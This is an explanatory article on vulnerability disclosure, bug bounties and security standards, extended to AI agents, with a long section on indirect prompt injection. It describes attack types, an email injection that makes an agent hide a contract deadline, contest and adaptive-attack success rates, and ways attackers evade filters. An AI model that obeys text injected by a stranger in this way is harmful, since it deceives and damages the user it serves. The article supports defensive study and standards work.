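# Security standards, mandatory rules, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties for AI systems and agents

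## How software security handles flaws, and what is different about AI agents

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker can exploit to read private data (a loss of confidentiality), alter data or behaviour without permission (a loss of integrity), or stop the system from working (a loss of availability). Software makers have an established process for handling vulnerabilities. Outsiders report them privately, the maker fixes the product, both sides publish what they know, and the vulnerability gets a number in a public catalogue. Some makers also pay the finder. Written standards describe how to do this well, and in some sectors and countries the law requires it.

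AI developers, standards bodies and governments are now adapting these practices to AI systems, especially AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can send email, run code or buy things as well as answer questions. The adaptation is awkward because one sentence in an email can lead an agent to do damage, even if its program code has no mistakes. People in the field therefore also use the broader term "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of an AI system's safety, security or other policies, with or without an attacker. For example, a hiring model has a flaw if it marks down applicants from one postcode against its owner's rules.

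### One bug, from discovery to payment

curl is a free program, with a companion library, that moves data across the internet. Other software makers build it into their products, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at over twenty billion. In early 2020 Stenberg rewrote the part of curl that talks to a SOCKS5 proxy, a go-between server that connects to other machines on a user's behalf. The proxy's protocol allows host names (the "example.com" part of an address) of at most 255 bytes. Given a longer name, curl should have looked up the address itself and handed over only the result. In the new code, a variable that recorded this decision lost its value whenever the proxy answered slowly. curl then copied the overlong name into a block of memory that could be too small for it, and overwrote whatever lay next door. The technical name for this is a heap buffer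 overflow. Attackers prize such bugs because the overwritten memory can crash a program or, in bad cases, let them run their own code in it.

According to Stenberg's *how i made a heap overflow in curl* (2023), the mistake went undiscovered for 1,315 days, although the project regularly ran several automated code analysers on the file. "Reading the code now it is impossible not to see the bug," Stenberg wrote. Jay Satiro found the bug and reported it to the project on 30 September 2023. That date and the ones that follow come from curl's advisory, *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023).

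Satiro reported the discovery privately to the project through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting platforms. This process is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder reports a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it, and publication follows after a fix or an agreed deadline. An organisation that wants such reports sets up a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), a published channel and set of rules for receiving them without paying the finders. The rules normally include a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw the programme accepts, and often a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

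The next step is triage, the sorting of incoming reports by validity, severity and owner. Many reports sent to a large company are mistaken, already known or meant for somebody else. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies, advises companies to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days. It also advises them to keep reports out of the ordinary customer-support queue, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them. The curl project judged Satiro's report valid and rated the bug's severity High.

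Satiro also wrote the patch, a short code change that removes the fault. When a name is too long, curl now stops and returns an error instead of switching methods. The project added a test that recreates the situation, so that a later edit cannot bring the bug back unnoticed.

Meanwhile the bug was under embargo, a period of agreed secrecy. On 3 October the project used a closed mailing list to tell the makers of Linux distributions about it, because they package curl for their own users and needed time to prepare. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a disclosure coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that each extra party and each extra day makes a leak more likely. There was a minor leak in this case when the distributor Red Hat let its version of the patch become visible some hours early, and the company apologised.

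On 11 October the project released curl 8.4.0 and the advisory together. By then the bug had an identifier, CVE-2023-38545, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list that lets different organisations confirm they are discussing the same bug. A companion formula, CVSS, scores severity from 0 to 10. After reading the advisory, another researcher, RyotaK, told the project that the same mistake permitted a second, more limited misuse even where the memory block was large enough, and the project added this to the text.

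Satiro received 4,660 dollars, then the largest reward for a curl bug. Under the rules of the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source software, the curl project received a further 1,165 dollars. A bug bounty programme is a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports. The fix was published eleven days after the report, but it did not protect anyone who failed to install the new version. Deployment is up to the thousands of companies and individuals who run curl, often inside another product and without knowing it.

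### Where these practices came from

The *CVD Guide* records that CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures between finders and makers since 1988, but many researchers in the 1990s distrusted private reporting. They complained that companies sat on reports for months or threatened the people who sent them. These researchers favoured full disclosure, which means publishing every detail at once so that users can protect themselves and the maker has to act. Makers replied that this helped criminals exploit flaws before a fix existed. The guide accepts that publicising a flaw before a fix exists can give attackers an advantage, but it also states that no formula minimises the harm in every case.

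The compromise that spread was a deadline for publishing vulnerabilities. Researchers at Google had for over a decade let each vendor (the maker of the affected product) choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products. Project Zero gave vendors 90 days and then published whether or not there was a fix. By July 2025 the team had put 2,131 vulnerabilities under the deadline, and only 95 of them had become public without a patch. One vendor's response time on the same product fell by 40 percent over seven years. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group, and Project Zero concedes that some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from vendors changing the order in which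 they fixed flaws. Still, of the 1,927 vulnerabilities that the team has counted since February 2015, vendors fixed about 85 percent within 90 days and another 12 percent within a 14-day grace period. Reordering alone is unlikely to explain that, since many fixes had once taken over six months.

The deadline sometimes exposes users to an unfixed bug. Project Zero argued that turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much skill that anyone capable of it could find other bugs. AI has weakened that argument. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), which the team published in November 2026, reports that attackers with language models can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, and that the team finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Project Zero used to hold back the details for 30 days after a timely fix, to give users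 time to install it. It has dropped that allowance, along with most extensions, and now publishes 90 days after the report regardless of when the bug is fixed. It will cut the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The cut is gradual because vendors warned that a sudden one would give attackers a stock of unfixed bugs.

Three days later the AI developer Anthropic, whose models also find bugs in other people's software, made a similar change. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The company argues that the old norms assumed bugs were fixed at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same one. It reports that rediscovery is rising but gives no figure. Both policies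 deal with bugs that AI helps to find in ordinary software, which is a separate problem from repairing an AI model itself.

In October 1995 Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, offered $1,000 for "severe" security flaws in a test version and company merchandise for lesser bugs. Netscape would decide which flaws were severe, the Associated Press reported in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. It is still normal for the company that owes the reward to judge the claim.

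Government followed two decades later, when the US Department of Defense opened five public websites to outside hackers for under four weeks in the spring of 2016, in a trial named Hack the Pentagon. The first report came in after 13 minutes. The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) states that 1,410 participants sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid vulnerabilities not already reported. The trial cost 150,000 dollars, about half of it in rewards, so each usable finding cost a little under 1,100 dollars on average. The department considered the trial a great success and promised a permanent channel through which people could report vulnerabilities without fear of prosecution. The trial also showed the burden of triage, since nearly nine in ten reports were duplicates or invalid and the department paid HackerOne to filter them out.

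### Guidance, standards and legal duties

Security documents vary widely in how binding they are, and news coverage often blurs the differences. Guidance is advice from a body with authority or expertise, and an organisation can ignore it without breaking a rule. Examples include the 2026 disclosure guide from CISA and its partners, and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a sheet on AI agents that the US National Security Agency lists among its joint publications with the date 30 April 2026.

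A voluntary standard is more formal. Experts from companies and national bodies negotiate its text, and a company can adopt it, name it in a contract or invite an auditor to check its compliance. Two such standards, from the international bodies ISO and IEC, cover disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018, first published in 2014) covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes remedies. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019, first published in 2013) covers how the vendor investigates a report and repairs the product between those steps. The scope statement of 29147 covers only vendors who "choose to practice vulnerability disclosure".

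A harmonised standard is a voluntary standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to fill in the technical detail of an EU law. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may take another route, but must then prove on its own that it complies. Adoption in Europe does not by itself give a standard this status. The European standards body CEN adopted ISO/IEC 30111 unchanged in 2020, which obliged its national members to adopt the text as a national standard but did not by itself create a presumption of compliance with any law.

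On 2 September 2020, CISA (2020) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which ordered US federal civilian agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy for their internet-facing systems and to maintain the processes behind it. The White House budget office issued a memorandum on the same subject that day, which the Congressional Research Service described in *Cybersecurity* (2020). The directive does not apply to private companies, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires private suppliers to have such a policy too, as CISA and its partners note.

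### AI agents and the attacks on them

Unlike a conventional program, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, an AI model follows patterns learned from large amounts of data. A language model takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a developer surrounds the model with ordinary software that carries out its requests. For example, when the model outputs a request to search an inbox, the software runs the search and feeds the results back as text. The model then produces its next request, and so on until the task is done.

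An AI agent's model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests and the contents of a stranger's email all as text, and only its training helps it distinguish instructions to follow from content to read. When a chatbot confuses the two, it usually gives a bad answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake can send a payment or delete a file.

Researchers have names for the main kinds of attack. The examples below are harmless on purpose; the same mechanisms serve worse ends.

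| Attack | What happens | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | An attacker types text into an AI application, and the model takes it as an instruction that overrides those of the application's owner. | A visitor tells a shop's support chatbot to answer only in rhyme, and it does so for the rest of the conversation. |
| Indirect prompt injection | An attacker places text in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it for somebody else takes it as an instruction. | A recipe page contains a line asking AI readers to mention pineapples, and an agent's summary of the page ends with pineapples. |
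| Jailbreak | A user finds input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. | A model whose developer has banned swearing swears when the user frames the request as a scene in a play. |
| Adversarial example | An attacker changes an input slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the model misjudges it. | A photograph of a cat with a few altered pixels comes back with the label "toaster". |
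| Data poisoning | An attacker plants material in the data from which a model learns. | A newsletter's fans mark every issue as "not spam" until the filter lets through anything that resembles it. |
| Model extraction | An attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy. | A student submits thousands of film reviews to a paid rating service and trains a free imitation on the scores. |

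Direct injection and jailbreaks overlap, and many writers use the terms loosely. A useful distinction is that a direct injection overrides the instructions of whoever set up the application, while a jailbreak gets past a prohibition set by the model's developer. One message can do both. In an indirect injection, by contrast, the victim is the user, who has done nothing unusual, which is why this attack matters so much for agents.

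Some of these attacks are older than chatbots. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, trace poisoning back to a talk at a 2004 conference on spam. They identify CVE-2019-20634 as the first entry in the CVE catalogue for a problem that arose from a machine-learning model. An email filter from the security company Proofpoint revealed enough of its scoring for outsiders to build an imitation of it, and the remedy was to reveal less. The terminology is still changing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a new draft of the official US taxonomy of such attacks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is open for public comment until 18 December 2026. It refers to "SI systems" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place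 of "AI".

### What the software model takes for granted

The curl case went smoothly because one project owned the code, Satiro knew whom to tell, and the project could fix the flaw without anyone's permission. These conditions don't always hold for conventional software, and CERT/CC's handbook has a chapter on products that several organisations assemble from each other's parts. Agents are usually built this way. One company trains the model, another builds the agent, others supply the tools, and the hostile text may be on a website that none of them owns. A flaw may also be transferable, meaning that it works on models from several developers, so a report to one developer leaves the rest exposed.

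The curl fault was also reproducible. The advisory lists the conditions for the overflow, and anyone who recreated them could trigger it. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Cattell and colleagues add that companies run most consumer models on their own servers and change them without a visible version number, so after a repair nobody outside the company can check what the old model did. They use a spam filter to show how this changes what is worth reporting. One unwanted email getting through isn't worth a report, because everyone expects a filter to make mistakes, but an easy method for getting any email through is. Judging the cases in between requires statistics, which maintainers of ordinary code seldom need when they assess a flaw.

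The patch in version 8.4.0 made an overlong host name produce an error every time, which fixed the flaw for everyone who updated. A model has no equivalent line of code for a developer to correct. The developer can retrain the model, change its design, put filters around it or narrow its permitted uses, but each of these tends to make an attack rarer without making it impossible. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, lists whether models can be "patched" at all among its open questions.

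Finally, Satiro and Stenberg agreed on what a fault was. Nobody disputes that a program is faulty if it writes outside its own memory, and Project Zero finds that it and the developers it reports to rarely disagree even about severity. With AI, people can disagree about what counts as a vulnerability at all. Piao and colleagues describe one view that AI vulnerabilities are special, because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data and so don't fit the usual picture of an attack. They also describe a second view that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it targets a database or a language model. The second view works well for an agent that forwards somebody's inbox to a stranger, but it helps much less with Cattell and colleagues' example of a moderation model on a social network. Such a model enforces a long and intricate set of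 rules for billions of people, and a wrongly deleted post may be a flaw in the system or one of the errors that its owner already expects. An outsider cannot easily tell which, even with a damning set of examples, and the company can reject a sound report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check.

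## How often agents can be hijacked, and why a fix is rarely complete

People disagree less about whether indirect prompt injection counts as a flaw, because nobody wants an email assistant to follow instructions from strangers. It is harder to determine how often these attacks succeed and what developers can do about them.

### How a hijack works

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example of a hijacking in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A user asks an AI agent whether any urgent emails have arrived. The agent fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input, alongside the developer's instructions and the user's question. One email, written by an attacker to look like marketing, contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the model complies, the software around it makes the change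 using the user's access, so the mail server receives an ordinary request from an authorised account. The user reads a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that has since changed its name, tests AI models for weaknesses such as hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as the latest form of an old problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Databases had the same problem when attackers typed commands into web forms that asked for a name. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers label which text comes from the user and which from a tool, but only training makes a model give the user's instructions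 priority.

### What testers have measured

In January 2025 CAISI tested agents built on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a free test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each test the agent has a legitimate task, and the material it reads contains an attack. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81 percent of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three simulations. Since the model was the same, the first figure was low mostly because the attacks were old.

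Competitions are one way to collect new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long contest in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks against agents running on 22 models and caused over 60,000 policy violations. Dziemian and colleagues report on a later contest run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Excluding duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2 percent.

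The contestants hijacked every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants hijacked even the most resistant model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

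More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between resistance to hijacking and scores on a difficult science test. In *INFUSE (2026)*, a separate benchmark, attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of runs, compared with 8.4 percent for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

These rates do not translate directly into everyday risk, because contestants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely have either advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

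Gray Swan has held the contest repeatedly since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan also collects the attacks that work on many models into a benchmark. In a 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, Anthropic reports that attacks from this benchmark succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt and 1.0 percent with 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent.

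The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic's models and the others ran with different safeguards. Comparisons over time are also difficult. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic's later card reports 4.8 percent for the same model, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed how it ran the test.

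AI models can write the attacks too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had sixteen attacking agents work together, sharing notes and scores, with up to 320 tries per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers tried to make a model take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as logging a blood-pressure reading for a user who had asked for a tutoring session. The model therefore could not pass just by recognising that an action was dangerous.

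The researchers work at Google DeepMind. Attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest now succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1 percent of the time. But the attacking agents, when run on Gemini 4 Argon, hijacked that same model in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full budget. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were hijacked in 99. The team had switched off the defences that Google places around Gemini, so these results describe the model alone.

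*BrowseSafe++ (2026)* found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on seven web-browsing agents. Fixed injections worked on at most 4 percent of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts, success rose to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 percent against the other five. Attacks on the two strongest agents succeeded much less often when the aim was to make them change something in an application (8 and 29 percent) than when it was only to corrupt an answer.

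Attack success rates also differed widely in Anthropic's tests with Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. One version of Shade succeeded in 2.68 percent of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, while a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.93 percent. Gray Swan had trained both versions on the scenarios used in the tests, an advantage real attackers would lack, and Anthropic regards the second result as a stress test.

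### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If p is 0.1 percent, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance.

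An attacker can also spread the attempts across many people. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them.

The formula is only a first approximation because real attempts are rarely independent. The table compares its predictions with measured results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a Gray Swan test. That test used "very strong" attacks, so the single-attempt rate is far above the 0.5 percent measured for the same model in the competition.

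| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
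| Claude Sonnet 5, web browsing | 2.05% | up to 64 | 73% | 31% | *BrowseSafe++* |
| GPT-5.5, web browsing | 0.49% | up to 64 | 27% | 65% | *BrowseSafe++* |

The formula usually overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts, mainly because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate would be 50 percent after one attempt and still 50 percent after a hundred, but the formula would predict near certainty after ten.

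Sending the same prompt again also adds less than trying a new one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component (2026)* measured this on a small open-weight model, where the most effective kind of attack worked about half the time. It estimates that at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.6 percent of the time with varied prompts, and 93.6 percent of the time with one repeated prompt. The thousand identical emails are an extreme case, since text that fails on one agent will probably fail on most others that run the same model.

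The formula's prediction is too low in the GPT-5.5 row because the attacker revised the text after each failure, which raised the chance of success as the attempts went on. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also make detection more likely, and a developer who notices an attack early can block later attempts.

A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do, and developers would also need to publish results for many attempts. When VentureBeat compared three developers' safety documents, only one included such figures. Google DeepMind's researchers have since published these figures for Gemini.

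### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these tests counts attacks on real users. People do plant injections for their own benefit. Kurakin and colleagues mention authors who put instructions into research papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. Security researchers have also repeatedly shown that injections work against commercial products, as with EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. But these examples don't show how many agents attackers have hijacked.

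User complaints would undercount successful attacks, because the most effective ones leave no trace in the agent's reply. Companies that scan what their agents read, as Anthropic does in many of its products, are better placed to count attempts. Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a low success rate matters, because an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. The harm still depends on how many of those texts are hostile, which no red-teaming contest can measure.

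### What a fix means for a model

Repairing a model usually makes an attack succeed less often but doesn't rule it out, so "fixed" can only mean a lower success rate for certain attacks over a certain number of attempts.

Developers can retrain a model on examples of attacks. This probably explains part of the improvement in recent models, but it can fail against attacks that the training did not cover. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, was among the 13 models that contestants hijacked. A new version of a model can also be less resistant than the previous one, because training changes the whole model and developers train for many goals at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Without such tests, users could not know whether an updated model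 had kept its resistance.

Another approach is to put a filter in front of the model. Anthropic's filter inspects what tools return and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. Against the stronger version of Shade, it cut the share of attempts that succeeded on Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 percent, but Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Attackers can also design text to get past a filter. Kurakin and colleagues report that in 2025 Milad Nasr and others tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90 percent.

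Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect dangerous hacking requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger Shade test, about 64 percent of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 went to the older model, and every successful attack occurred on requests the older model answered. Shade never hijacked Fable 5.1 in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. That result would overstate Fable 5.1's resistance if the classifier diverted the most dangerous attacks and left it with easier ones.

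Developers can also narrow an agent's permissions. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so an agent with no access to a payment tool cannot pay anyone, whatever instructions an email contains. This protects against the worst outcomes even when the model is fooled. It helps less when the harmful action uses a permission the task requires. The assistant that hid the contract deadline needed only permission to read emails and mark them as read. Kurakin and colleagues add that harmless steps can combine into a harmful one. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

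Finally, the software can ask the user to confirm important actions. This works if the user understands the request and has a reason to doubt it. Contest scenarios used actions related to the user's task, which are harder to recognise as hostile. Dziemian and colleagues also think an agent's full activity log is too long and complex for most people to check effectively.

It is hard to verify that any of these measures has worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that many failed the second time, even against the same model, so one failed rerun after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If n independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The Decoder reports that attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, which is compatible with a true rate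 of up to about 2.3 percent on scenarios of that kind. Showing that a rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a success, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

### Attacks that work on several models

Many attacks also work on models from other developers. In the reruns, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model, but attacks that had beaten Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. *BrowseSafe++* also points to shared weaknesses, since 28 percent of its tasks ended in a successful attack on all seven agents, although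 the attacker had worked on each agent separately.

Publishing such an attack after one developer has fixed it could therefore endanger users of the other models, where it would still work. To reduce this risk, the organisers of the Gray Swan contest gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to CAISI and the UK institute. They published only 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model.

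### Solving the problem or containing it

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. If that is right, developers should assume some attacks will succeed and should limit the damage they can do. Dziemian et al. and Kurakin et al. both recommend defences around the model as well as better training.

The falling success rates are the best reason for optimism. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers given ten attempts succeeded 33.6 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.7 percent against Fable 5.1. The attacks differed, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss. A criminal who copies a known attack or writes a few by hand now has a much smaller chance against the best models. Better models may also resist weaker automated attackers. When Kurakin and colleagues ran their attacking agents on Gemini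 3.8 Flash, they failed to hijack Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries in almost every scenario. Agents running on open-weight models, which criminals can also use, succeeded in at most about 3 percent of scenarios.

The same experiments support the case for containment, because a company that leaves an agent unchanged can expect it to become easier to hijack as attackers get stronger models. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 82 percent of attacks within 150 tries when the attacking agents ran on the same model, but only 31 percent when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

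## Security standards for AI systems and agents

Security standards help a company that expects some prompt injections to succeed decide what limits to place on its agent, and they give its customers a way to check that those limits exist. Most standards for AI agents are unfinished or advisory, so companies use standards for ordinary computer systems and work out for themselves what those mean for an agent.

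### From an attack to a certificate

A checkable standard usually builds on a taxonomy, a list that names and defines the known kinds of attack. NIST published one for AI in January 2024 and updated it in 2025. Hamin and colleagues meant it to give later standards a common vocabulary. Each attack has a code, so an engineer in one company and an auditor in another can tell they mean the same one. The taxonomy describes defences but doesn't require any.

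Requirements come from a catalogue of controls. A control is a safeguard that one organisation can put in place and another can check, such as a log of every login. NIST's catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and add-ons to controls. Government agencies and private companies build their security programmes on it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security*. No system needs all of them, so NIST also publishes three baselines, which are selections of controls for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm.

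A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, whereas a baseline is the same for a payroll database and a hospital's booking system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay's writers can select controls, modify them, add advice and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

An assessor then checks whether a system meets the selected controls. In the US government, a senior official reads the assessor's findings and decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system run. For the main ISO/IEC security standards, a private certification firm does the audit and issues a certificate, which is normally valid for three years with yearly checks.

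In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of its first AI overlay. The overlay covers predictive AI, meaning models that sort or forecast, such as those that screen job applications. NIST matches the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy with controls that would hinder them, notes which controls an organisation should already have from the moderate baseline, and tailors the controls to the specific use.

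The outline works through eleven controls and lists nearly fifty more candidates. NIST adds explanatory text to all eleven but keeps the catalogue's wording of the requirements. For vulnerability scanning, it also suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses. Six of the eleven are not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that follows the overlay takes on extra controls.

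### Least privilege in an email agent

Least privilege, control AC-06 in the catalogue, means people and programs get only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The principle dates from the 1970s. NIST's outline also applies it to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and advises organisations to consider giving automated services their own identities instead of shared ones.

Suppose a company wants an agent that summarises a manager's unread email every morning and marks the messages as read. To meet the control, the company has to work out what access this task requires and grant nothing more. The agent needs to read the inbox and mark messages as read, but not to send or delete messages, open the manager's files or see anyone else's mail. It should also have its own account, so that the company can tell from the logs whether the manager or the agent did something, and can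 cut off the agent without locking out the manager.

The mail service may not offer permissions narrow enough for the task. Google's Gmail lets an outside program ask for read-only access, but the permission for marking a message as read also allows the program to send mail. The company can limit the model's access by running a small program between the model and Gmail that holds the broad permission and passes on only requests to read messages or mark them as read.

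NIST's manual for assessors, SP 800-53A, tells them to examine documents, interview staff and test the system. For this agent, an auditor might ask for the following.

| Evidence | What the auditor learns from it |
|---|---|
| A list of the agent's permissions, with a reason for each | Whether every permission matches a task |
| Settings exported from the mail service and the program in between | Whether the real permissions match the list |
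| An interview with the person who approved the access | Whether somebody made a decision or just accepted the default |
| Logs of the agent's actions | Whether the agent has its own identity, and which permissions it never uses |
| Records of past reviews | Whether the company removes permissions when the task changes |
| A live attempt to send a message through the agent's account | Whether the system refuses |

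The live test produces a clear result after one or two attempts because the refusal comes from ordinary software, whereas testing the model's own resistance can take thousands of attempts.

But an agent could pass all of these checks and still hide the contract deadline from its user, as in the example from Dziemian and colleagues, because the attack used only permissions that the task requires. Even a read-only agent can put false information in a summary. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky together. If an agent can read private mail and open web pages, an attacker may be able to make it send out what it has read. Auditors can catch such combinations only if they review the permissions together.

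Cross (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* that Obsidian Security, a security vendor, found that conventional security tools routinely miss agents gaining more access than they should have.

Other controls in NIST's outline deal with hostile input, but they suit predictive models better than agents. One entry recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as existing tools check for database injection. This is practical for sensor readings but harder for email, where an attacker's instruction and a colleague's request can look alike because both are ordinary prose. One candidate control would restrict input to trusted sources, but an email agent with that restriction would miss messages from new customers.

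The outline also has an entry on quality metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that fails the metrics, but each organisation defines its own. A company that tolerates a 10 percent attack success rate could therefore comply as fully as one that tolerates 0.1 percent.

### What NIST has planned and what has appeared

NIST announced at the time that the 2025 edition of the taxonomy updated and restructured the material on generative AI. The draft successor, SP 2400-102 of 9 November 2026, concentrates on agents. According to NIST (2026), it has a separate index of attacks on agents, so an overlay could refer to each of these attacks by its own code. The January outline still uses the codes of the 2025 edition, and its entry on least privilege cites two codes for poisoning attacks and none for prompt injection. NIST will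 have to revisit how it matches controls to attacks before it can publish an overlay for agents.

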